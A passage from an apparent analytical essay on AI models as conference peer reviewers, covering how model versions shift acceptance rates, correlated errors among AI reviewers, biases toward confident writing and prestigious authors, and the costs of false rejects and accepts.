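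### New versions of one model

Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, so an annual conference would probably use a new model each time. In a preregistered test of how such a change affects verdicts, Guo measured the share of randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions that each model rated 3 or 4, the two accept ratings on a four-point scale.

Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 submissions on the accept side, and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, put 10% there. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. Gemini 3.8 Flash put 68% of 60 submissions on the accept side, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released ten weeks later, put 15% there. Again, no paper went from reject to accept. Some of the Gemini drop may come from a change in model size, because Flash is a small model.

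The main sample of 24 papers is smaller, but it includes the versions in between:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Share on the accept side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% |
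| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 4% |
| Human reviewers | | 31% |

Newer versions of a model are not always harsher, so a conference can't assume that scores will fall after an upgrade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the newer Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each one.

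To find the cause of the Claude drop, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining critiques. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique of the same paper lowered the accept share by an average of 35 points across the two raters. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

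The newer version seems to be stricter partly because it finds more real faults. That makes it a better critic, but the papers are no worse than when Opus 4.6 reviewed them, and a conference that kept its old cutoff would reject most of them.

Telling the models what share of papers to accept made the problem worse. Guo told them in the prompt that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 then favored accepting 92% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. A model that reads one paper at a time can't directly tell whether that paper is in the top 30%.

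### How a similar ranking can give different verdicts

On another 57 papers in Guo's study, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 mostly agreed about which papers were better, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their percentile estimates. But Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of those papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%.

A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old and a new version score five papers out of 100, and the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 55:

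| Paper | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 |
| B | 70 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 48 |
| D | 50 | 33 |
| E | 40 | 21 |

The old version accepts A, B and C. The new version ranks the papers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.9, but it accepts only A because its scores are generally lower and the threshold is fixed.

If the conference instead accepted the two highest-ranked papers, the drop in scores wouldn't change how many it accepted. But the old version would choose A and B, and the new one A and C, so B would still lose its place because of the upgrade.

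A fixed threshold can fail in two ways, and Guo found both. First, the cutoff for a score can change between versions of a model. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 did so only above about the 52nd. Second, models with similar cutoffs can place the papers at different percentiles. The two Gemini models had cutoffs at about the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but Flash gave the papers a median percentile of 75 and Hydrogen 56.5.

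### Different models

AI models, even those from the same company, can disagree about the ranking of papers as well as their scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) gave the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions to six AI reviewers. The share rated a weak accept or better was 7% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 17% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 80% for Gemini 4 Argon, 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each possible rating instead of text.

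Accepting a fixed share of papers by rank would remove those differences in generosity, but the models would still rank the papers differently. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. At 0.15, two models hardly agree about which papers are better, and many of those near the cutoff would get a different decision if the organisers had chosen another company's model.

How strict a model is depends on its instructions as well as its name and version. Gemini 4 Argon put 80% of papers on the accept side in Leysen and colleagues' test but 33% in Guo's. The two tests used different papers and different instructions. Leysen and colleagues asked for a rating on a six-level scale, without a written review. Guo asked for the review first, used a four-level scale, and told the models not to inflate scores. When he removed that last instruction, the accept share of each of the four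 models he tested rose by 8 to 21 points. In another test he replaced the standing instructions that Anthropic's software gives the model with a single line, and the accept share for Opus 4.6 fell from 82% to 57%. A conference that wants stable verdicts has to keep the prompt, the review form and the software the same, as well as the model.

### Fixing the version, averaging runs and accepting by rank

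A conference can address much of this by using one version of the AI for every paper, running it several times and averaging the scores, then accepting a set share of papers from the top of the ranking. Human committees also have a limited number of places, so ranking papers is not unusual.

If a conference uses a single version of an AI, every author faces the same standard. This is easy for one year, since an AI can review all the papers in a day. Keeping the same version for several years is harder because companies replace their models within months, though a conference could save a copy of a model that anyone can download. The choice of version would still be somewhat arbitrary, and an author rejected under Opus 5.5 could fairly point out that Opus 4.6 would have ranked the paper higher.

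Averaging scores from several runs reduces the effect of random variation. If the runs are independent, the average of four has half the standard deviation of one. If a paper's long-run average score is half a point above the cutoff, and the model's scores for it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, one run would reject the paper about 16% of the time, but an average of four would reject it only about 2% of the time. Noisier models need more runs, and it would take about seven from Gemini 3.5 Flash to match the precision of one from GPT-5.5.

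This is affordable. Leysen and colleagues' 23,652 short reviews cost about $1,380 at list prices, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, ten reviews for each of 25,000 papers would cost about $14,500. Longer reviews like those at AAAI-26, which cost up to a dollar each, could raise the total to $250,000.

Averaging helps least when a paper is close to the cutoff. If the paper's long-run average is only a tenth of a point above the cutoff, one run would reject it 42% of the time, and an average of four would still reject it 34% of the time. A conference could reasonably send such papers to human reviewers.

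Averaging also can't fix a cutoff that is in the wrong place. Huang and Zhou averaged up to five runs of GPT-4o-mini on about 230 papers and accepted every paper that scored at least 6. Cohen's kappa stayed at about 0.05, hardly better than chance, however many runs they used. Extra runs made each score more precise, but most scores were still on the same side of the cutoff.

Accepting by rank fixes that problem, as long as the scores separate the papers. With the newer Mistral model in Zhang and Yang's study, 86% of pairs of proposals were tied, so a conference would have had to break most ties by lot. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 59% between the two Mistral versions, and by 37% for Qwen and 39% for Gemma, which had far fewer ties. Adjusting the scale can't undo a real change in order, because two papers with the same old score may have different new scores.

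Guo tried the same remedy on ICLR 2027 submissions by having each version accept its own top 30%. The two Opus versions each picked 17 of 56 papers and shared about 12 of them. The two Gemini versions each picked 18 of 60 and shared 13. In both pairs, the newer version rejected more than a quarter of the papers that the older one accepted. The versions still agreed much more than they did under the fixed threshold, and more than the NeurIPS committees, which each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

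A rule based only on rank would also accept a paper with a false main theorem if the AI ranked it high enough.

Compared with the models' own ratings, the top-30% rule raised agreement between versions by 26 percentage points for Opus and 38 for Gemini. Guo also checked whether ranking brought the verdicts closer to those of human reviewers, using the average of three initial human ratings for each paper. It made no clear difference for any of the four models.

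## Errors that AI reviewers share, and the writing they reward

If a conference kept one version of a model, averaged many runs and accepted papers by rank, a paper would get nearly the same decision every time. Repeating the review would therefore not help a good paper that the model underrates.

### Three chances or one

Suppose a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each of three conferences, and the three committees decide independently. The chance that all three reject it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so authors who keep resubmitting have an 87.5% chance of getting it accepted somewhere. If all three conferences instead use the same AI model, and the model rejects the paper, the paper will be rejected at all three.

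Using the same model at three conferences can keep more good papers from being published even if the model is no worse than a human committee. Suppose the model and the human committees each accept half of the good papers they review. Each conference then accepts as many good papers with the model as it did with a committee. But if the model makes the same decision about a paper each time, all three conferences reject half of the good papers, compared with one in eight under independent committees.

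Independent reviewing also gives bad papers more chances. A flawed paper with a 30% chance at each of three conferences gets into at least one 66% of the time, while a shared model that spots the flaw keeps it out of all three. Sharing a model therefore helps with the papers it judges correctly and hurts with the rest, and people have no second opinion to help them identify its mistakes.

Human committees aren't fully independent either, because they share many standards and prejudices. Suppose half of the good papers are fashionable and have an 80% chance of acceptance at each conference, while the other half are unfashionable and have a 20% chance. The average chance is still 50%, but only 74% of the good papers are accepted somewhere within three tries. Human committees are probably closer to this case than to full independence. Conferences that used different companies' models would also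 fall between full independence and complete agreement, because those models often rank papers differently.

Shared errors also limit what a conference gains by adding reviewers. If n reviewers make errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the error in their average score has a variance of

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times that of a single reviewer. With four independent reviewers this is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.625, and it never falls below 0.5 however many reviewers the conference adds.

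### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues argue against automating peer review, based partly on a comparison of AI and human reviews from ICLR 2026. For 60 papers, they generated new reviews with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used software that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists, and scored how close the lists were. A higher score means the reviews are more similar, and the maximum is 1.

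| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The second row is more worrying, because reviews of different papers should have little in common. Some of the similarity comes from stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews each appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

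The gap was much smaller among the reviews that people submitted to ICLR. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. Reviewers presumably used more varied models and prompts than the simulation, which used two models and one prompt. Some of the other reviews also had AI help, which would shrink the gap.

The AI scores were alike too. They had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.15 with human scores.

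### Shared truth or shared error

Similar wording in AI reviews is weak evidence that the reviewers share errors. Two reviews can use the same phrases to make different criticisms, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, and two reviewers can agree because both have correctly noticed a false theorem.

The scores are more informative. In the same data, two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.18, and a human reviewer's score correlated at 0.26 with GPT-5.1's and 0.12 with Claude's. If the two models shared only what human reviewers also share, their scores should correlate at about 0.17 (0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18). They actually correlated at 0.49, which suggests that the models have something else in common. It could be an ability to spot real flaws that people overlook, or a taste that has little to do with quality.

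In the study of *Nature* papers, scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. By this measure, 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviews matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviews.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, and criticisms drawn from two short lists are more likely to match. The researchers limited AI reviews to five criticisms, and these reviews averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. When the researchers adjusted for length, AI reviewers still repeated each other roughly three times as often as people did. A typical AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, compared with about 0.3 matches for a typical human criticism in another person's review.

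Most of the criticisms that the AI reviewers repeated were probably correct. The scientists rated between 82% and 86% of each model's criticisms correct, and 82% of those that no human reviewer had raised. But the most common complaint about the AI reviews, in 54 of 260 comments on their weaknesses, was that they ignored the norms of a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A model that makes this criticism of one such paper will probably make it of the next, and a second model trained on similar text may well do the same.

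*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that the latest models take most of their criticisms from the appendix, which holds supplementary details, while human reviewers give more weight to the main text. The pattern appeared across models and conferences, but not in earlier models. Even if every one of those criticisms is correct, together they could make a paper with a strong idea look careless and contribute to a wrong verdict.

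### When every adjudicator agrees

The Cat Anomaly's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences. Nine AI adjudicators then decided whether to accept the papers, working from either the AI reviews or the original human ones. For one paper that a conference had rejected, all nine voted to accept after reading the AI reviews, but most voted to reject after reading the human reviews.

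The nine adjudicators unanimously disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. If each had disagreed on 30% of papers independently, all nine would have disagreed on only about two papers in 100,000.

The adjudicators were far from independent, but they weren't necessarily wrong. Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would disagree with a typical conference on about 17% of papers, because the conference's decisions are so noisy. Nine ideal predictors would all disagree with it on the same papers. The lower figure for human reviews isn't a fair comparison either, because the conferences had based their decisions on those reviews.

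When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Even combined, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The panel of eight AI reviewers did agree with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is quite good value at AAAI's price of less than a dollar per AI review. But the result also means that a conference can't keep improving accuracy by adding models, especially where the models share a weakness. For finance papers, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that an AI referee could assess correctness and clarity but not importance. Eight referees with that weakness would judge importance little better than one.

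A conference could try to make the AI reviewers differ, but disagreement only helps if each reviewer has noticed something real. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses several AI agents to search the literature and question the paper, and each run can take a different path. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for the simpler systems that were not specially trained for reviewing. In *ReviewerToo*, AI reviewers with different personas also disagreed substantially, but two of the personas that diverged most, the permissive and critical ones, gave nearly useless verdicts.

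### Human reviews are becoming more alike

Human reviewers also seem to be becoming less independent. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an LLM to list the problems raised in each review and identify those shared by reviews of the same paper. He measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap averaged 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the other two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

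AI use probably explains part of the rise. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. To test whether similar wording had made the problems easier to match, Gusev had an LLM rewrite human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their content. This raised the overlap by less than one percentage point.

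But overlap also rose among pairs that the detector had not flagged, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have used AI in ways that left no trace in the text, such as asking it for a list of weaknesses and then writing the review themselves. If so, even though nobody decided to give AI a vote, ICLR is already losing some of the independence between reviewers that makes it useful to have several.

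These problems could compound if companies train new AI reviewers on published reviews that older models wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews made a model's ratings and written comments less varied. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. A system trained on curated official reviews kept more of its variety, so the data can be cleaned, at least while enough human-written reviews remain.

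### The reward for confident writing

An author can't easily exploit a human reviewer's quirks, because the author doesn't know who will review the paper. If every paper goes to one known model, the author can learn what it scores highly.

Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 60 papers without any new experiments, and AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.87 points higher than rejected ones. The two studies used different models and papers, but a gain of about half that size could raise many papers above an acceptance cutoff. Conferences forbid authors to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, but they generally let authors use AI to improve their writing.

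Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues took 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 write several versions of each to test which features of the writing affect AI reviews. One pair of versions differed in how confidently they stated the same findings. Another pair differed in whether the English read like a native or non-native speaker's, with correct grammar in both. Six models then reviewed the papers.

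All six preferred the confident version. These are the results for four of them, with a score of 4.5 as the cutoff for acceptance:

| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
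| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

Many of Gemini's reversals are probably noise, since its scores for an unchanged paper also vary a lot. Claude's reversals are not noise, and it would have accepted about a fifth of the papers only if the authors sounded confident.

The experiment shows a penalty for caution more clearly than a reward for boasting. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma3, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words such as "may" or "appears" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reviewer could reasonably think that a paper full of hedges claims less. The cautious versions also matched the originals somewhat less well than the confident ones did in an automated check of factual consistency (0.895 and 0.965, where 1 is a perfect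 match), though removing the hedges closed part of the gap.

Even so, the bias is bad for science, because authors who are candid about the limits of their evidence would do worse than authors who describe the same evidence more confidently.

The results for non-native English were much more encouraging. The native and non-native versions received nearly identical average scores, and no model showed a significant preference. To check that the test could detect a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to style, and all three then clearly favoured the native version.

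### Names, prestige and disclosure

AI reviewers are also influenced by who wrote a paper, if they can see the authors' details. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) changed only those details and found that the models strongly favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and past publications could also tip borderline decisions, while the effects of gender were smaller and appeared in only some models. The biases were larger in the probabilities a model assigned to each possible rating than in its final rating, so final ratings alone can understate a model's bias.

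Most large machine learning conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers, so having an AI read only the anonymous paper removes most of the bias towards particular affiliations with almost no extra work. This may fail when the AI can identify the paper anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised few new submissions in Guo's test, so memory is a small risk for papers under review. Web search is a bigger risk because many authors post a preprint with their names on it, but a conference can stop an AI reviewer from looking up the paper more reliably than it can stop a human.

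Anonymity doesn't hide what authors say about their use of AI. ICLR has required authors to disclose any use of LLMs, and for 2027 the disclosure has its own mandatory section. Leysen and colleagues changed only this statement and found that the disclosure could lower some AI reviewers' ratings, enough to turn some acceptances into rejections. If authors learn of this, those who disclose honestly will be at a disadvantage. Human reviewers may react the same way, but Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested this. A conference could remove the statement before an AI reviewer sees the paper.

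### People reward style too

Human reviewers have many of these biases. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the same scientific content lower when the abstract was in less native-sounding English, though the evidence was preliminary. Another study found that the medical journal *Stroke* gave lower priority to submissions from countries where English is not the main language, even after adjusting for other differences. Current AI reviewers might be fairer on this point than the people they would replace. King and Worthington list other known faults of human review, including bias about authors and topics and resistance to unorthodox findings.

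Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread over many reviewers and partly cancel, while AI errors are concentrated in a few models. This is right about individual quirks but less convincing about bias towards prestige. If most reviewers favour famous universities, three committees will all favour them and the bias won't cancel, so the difference between human and AI bias is one of degree.

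Bias is also easier to measure in AI reviewers than in human ones. A conference can give a model two versions of a paper that differ in one respect, do this for hundreds of papers, and change the system if the scores differ. It would struggle to run the same test on thousands of volunteer reviewers, and it couldn't correct them all. But this only helps if the conference runs the tests and acts on the results.

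Another reply is that better writing deserves a better score. If a rewrite helps readers follow the argument, the paper has improved, and a tool that does this makes reviewing fairer to authors who have no fluent colleague to help them. Some of the 0.45 points may reflect this improvement. But Baumann and colleagues found that most of the changes were stylistic, and that the more substantive ones were mostly new interpretations that the experiments did not support. Only AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers, and human reviewers might have preferred them too.

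### What authors would do about it

Once authors know that an AI will judge their papers, they will write for it. Baumann and colleagues found that their 60 papers became more alike after rewriting: the average similarity between abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The change is modest, but it came from one round of rewriting, and authors could keep rewriting until the AI's score stopped rising. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push papers towards similar arguments and conclusions.

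AI reviewers can also influence which research people do. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, distinguishes checks of a paper's integrity from checks that stand in for its scientific quality. The first kind, such as looking for fake citations or plagiarism, is relatively uncontroversial. The second kind looks for statistical significance, preregistration (a public plan made before the study) or results that survive many alternative analyses, any of which good research can lack. If an AI rewards these features, authors will spend more time on them and less on theory or exploratory work. Hullman argues that this happens even when the AI only informs human reviewers, because its checks still direct their attention.

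Some of that shift would be welcome. The ICML authors who ran extra experiments after feedback from Google's tool may well have improved their papers. But extra experiments take time and computing power, and a small team with an original idea may have less of both to spare than a large team with a routine result.

Hullman does not think conferences need to wait for an AI reviewer that nobody can game, because authors will adapt to any automated policy that directs attention. Instead, she wants developers to state their assumptions about each check, including how it relates to the quality they care about and what it will encourage. For instance, a conference that rewards robustness checks could say that it expects fewer exploratory papers as a result, and its members could then debate whether they want that.

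## What wrong decisions cost authors

A false reject, where a conference turns down a paper that met its standard, mostly harms the paper's authors. A false accept, where it lets in a paper that fell short, mostly harms readers and the authors whose paper would otherwise have been accepted. An AI reviewer that makes fewer mistakes than a human committee could still do more harm if its mistakes are of the more harmful kind.

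### Who pays

A false reject delays publication because the authors have to revise the paper, wait for another deadline and go through another round of review. Meanwhile, another group may publish the same idea and get the credit. A student who needs the paper to graduate, or a researcher who needs it for a job, grant or visa application, can lose the opportunity over a delay of a few months. The next conference also has to find reviewers for a paper that should already have been published.

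Fear of rejection can also hurt readers if it leads authors to leave out the limitations of their work. In *REAL ML* (2022), a study of how machine learning researchers handle limitations, more than half of the interviewees mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely.

After a false accept, readers may trust a wrong result, build on it, and spend weeks working out why their own experiments fail. Somebody then has to write a correction. The bad paper's authors mostly benefit, at least until others discover the error. Because places are limited, a false accept can also push out a paper that deserved to get in, whose authors then suffer all the harms of a false reject.

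Organisers hear far more about false rejects than about false accepts. Authors know when their paper was rejected, but readers may never find out that an accepted paper was wrong, and authors who lost a place can't tell which paper took it. The complaints are also a skewed sample. According to *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025), the rejected papers discussed in Reddit posts about ICLR 2025 had a higher average score (6.53) than the accepted ones (6.45), probably because authors whose high-scoring papers were rejected are much more likely to post. Anyone who judged ICLR by those posts would greatly overestimate how often it rejects strong papers.

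### What happened to papers that NeurIPS rejected

Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, looking for similar titles that listed the original contact author.

| Where the paper ended up | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another conference or journal | 427 | 34% |
| Only on arXiv, a site for preprints | 177 | 14% |
| Only as a PDF elsewhere online | 76 | 6% |
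| Not found | 584 | 46% |

The 34% is weak evidence that revising and resubmitting may not be much of a remedy, though *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) cites it as such. It is a minimum, because the search would have missed papers that reappeared under a very different title. Many of the 584 missing papers may also have been weak ones that their authors were right to drop, but nobody knows how many were good.

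Of the 427 rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, 246 appeared at nine venues that Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier, led by AAAI with 72. NeurIPS had taken three months to decide, from June 6 to September 9, and the next AAAI deadline came six days later. An author who met that deadline lost about one review cycle. The paper can't have changed much in six days, so if AAAI accepted it, the two conferences' reviewers probably just disagreed.

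Newer data from ICLR are similar. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, could verify later citations for 69.8% of 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, traced 70.2% of rejected papers that had scored close to the cutoff. Some of the rest may have no later record to find. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, most ICLR submissions without a later record had been neither accepted nor posted as preprints. Perhaps three in ten rejected ICLR papers disappear this way, but again it is unclear how many deserved acceptance.

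### What acceptance adds to citations

Accepted papers receive more citations than rejected ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference acceptance causes. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' own rankings of their submissions. Among the papers that authors ranked high, accepted ones received an average of 27.4 citations over 16 months and rejected ones 12.4. Authors' high-ranked papers also received about twice as many citations as their low-ranked ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Papers therefore differ in ways that affect citations regardless of the conference's decision, and the accepted ones were probably better to begin with.

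*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that a clean answer would require a conference to accept some papers at random, and treats this as impossible. A conference could come close, though. In the NeurIPS experiments, the organisers accepted nearly all the papers on which the two committees disagreed. If they had drawn lots instead, comparing the later records of the accepted and rejected papers would have shown how much acceptance at NeurIPS matters. Some funders already draw lots. Wang notes that the Health Research Council of New Zealand awards one type of grant by ballot among applications that pass peer review, and that applicants favour the ballot by about two to one.

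### Students and researchers outside leading institutions

There is much less evidence about jobs, degrees and visas, and most of it is assertion or testimony. Baumann and colleagues write that acceptance at a top AI conference can change someone's career, but give no data. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, puts the key AI conferences on a par with *Nature*, which suggests that the stakes are high but doesn't measure them. A young researcher who started out in India replied to Recht's post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* that people there treat NeurIPS and ICML as the highest bar, and that hearing acceptance described as random left them feeling "broken".

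Students describe the same strain. In *How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (2020), five students said they sent repeatedly rejected papers to lower-rated venues, and the study also records "many tears". But none of the students mentioned abandoning a paper after several rejections, and four saw rejection as a useful experience. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) finds widespread negativity about the top conferences, but it draws on Reddit threads, which over-represent people with a grievance. These accounts make it plausible that a false reject sometimes leads to somebody losing a degree or a job, but they don't show how often this happens.

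*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) uses a better method. It compares the later publications and citations of scientists who narrowly missed a grant early in their careers with those of scientists who narrowly won one. Researchers could do the same for authors just above and just below a conference's cutoff.

Even without such a study, simple arithmetic shows why students are more exposed. Suppose every good paper has an even chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent. A student with one good paper has a 50% chance of ending the year with no acceptances, while a professor who co-authored six has less than a 2% chance. *Strengthening Subcommunities* makes the same point about senior researchers spreading their risk. Cortes and Lawrence add that companies have begun to use top-tier publications in performance reviews, where luck matters more because the period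 under review is short.

Researchers outside leading institutions may also have somewhat worse odds of acceptance. Ibrahim and colleagues compared borderline ICLR papers with the same review scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in the data up to 2025 and by 2.8 points in 2026. Only the 2026 gap passed their strictest statistical test. They found no evidence that the disadvantaged papers later did better than the others, which would have suggested that area chairs had held them to a higher standard. If anything, those papers received fewer citations, but this doesn't prove that the decisions were fair, because prestige itself attracts citations.

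Among 1,149 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those from less prestigious institutions ended up in lower-tier venues than expected given how much they had been revised. The gap is small, about a seventh of a tier. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that some authors can recover from a rejection and submit to another high-tier venue more easily than others. If so, a wrong rejection harms a student at a little-known university more than it harms one at Stanford.

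### How sure a conference should be before accepting

These costs determine how confident a conference should be that a paper meets its standard before accepting it. Let p be the probability that the paper meets the standard, A the cost of a false accept and R the cost of a false reject. Accepting the paper is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pR. Accepting is the better choice when pR is greater than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

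p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the conference should accept any paper that has a better than even chance of meeting the standard. The threshold rises to 75% if a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, and falls to 25% if the reverse is true. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so the conference doesn't have to measure either one on its own.

The rule requires a probability, and an AI's score isn't one, so the conference would first have to find out how often papers with a given score meet its standard. Suppose 40% of papers that score 6 meet it.

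Suppose a student submits a new way to compress language models, with working code, and the AI gives the paper a 6. If the method fails, readers will find out in an afternoon by running the code. If the conference wrongly rejects the paper, the student loses months. The program chairs therefore set the harm of a wrong acceptance (A) at 1 and the harm of a wrong rejection (R) at 3, which means they should accept any paper with more than a 25% chance of being good enough. They accept this one because a paper that scores a 6 has a better chance than that.

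A second paper also gets a 6. It claims that a model can safely decide which hospital patients need no further scans. Readers can't easily check this claim because the patient data are private, and a hospital might act on it, so the chairs set A at 9. R is still 3, because the authors would lose as much time as the student. The threshold is now 75%, so the chairs reject the paper. The AI was equally confident about both papers, but wrongly accepting this one could do more harm, and better AI predictions would not change that.

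Better predictions also wouldn't settle how bad each error is. Another chair might look at the student's paper and decide that unreliable methods waste so much of other people's time that A should be 6. The threshold would then be 67%, and this chair would reject the paper. The two chairs may agree about the paper, the AI's accuracy and the number of hours readers would lose, but they make different value judgments about how many lost afternoons are as bad as one student's delayed degree. Lawrence observes in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* that many arguments between reviewers come down to a subjective opinion about which error matters more.

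An AI trained to reproduce past decisions will also reproduce whatever balance between A and R past committees had, even if no one would defend that balance today.

When an AI screens papers for early rejection, A is small, because passing on a weak paper only wastes the time of a few human reviewers, who can still reject it. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is 20 times as bad as wasting one set of reviews, the rule's threshold is 1/21, and the AI should reject only papers with less than about a 5% chance of meeting the standard.

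Final decisions are harder because more papers may pass the threshold than there are places. The conference then has to rank them, and the last paper it accepts shows how it weighs false accepts against false rejects. If that paper has a 60% chance of meeting the standard, the conference is in effect treating a false accept as one and a half times as bad as a false reject. Organisers who think this gives too little weight to the harm to authors could add places.

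Wang compared several ways of picking extra papers from ICLR's rejects, enough to increase the number of accepted papers by 10%. The rejects with the highest average scores were later cited more than randomly chosen ones. Those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were cited about as much as randomly chosen ones. If citations are a fair measure, this suggests that a conference that wants to reject fewer good papers would do better to lower its cutoff than to let each reviewer rescue a favourite.

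### What one percentage point means

If an AI decided on AAAI-26's 22,977 papers and wrongly rejected one more in every hundred than people did, it would turn down about 230 more good papers. AAAI-26 had roughly 2.6 authors per submission, so this would affect some 600 people. If each paper lost one three-month review cycle, the delays would total more than 57 years. At three reviews per paper, other conferences would need nearly 700 extra reviews.

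By the same arithmetic, an AI that made one percentage point fewer false rejects would spare as many authors, and human committees have plenty of room to improve. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each committee rejected papers that the other accepted, on average about 11.5% of all the papers in the test. At a conference the size of AAAI-26, the same share would be some 2,600 papers. Many of them would be borderline papers that a committee could reasonably reject, but the real number of human false rejects could still be several times 230.

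Most studies of AI reviewers have used a few hundred papers, which is too few to detect a difference of one percentage point in the false-reject rate. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within one point either way would require about 3,500 papers.

### Delay, careless reviews and preprints

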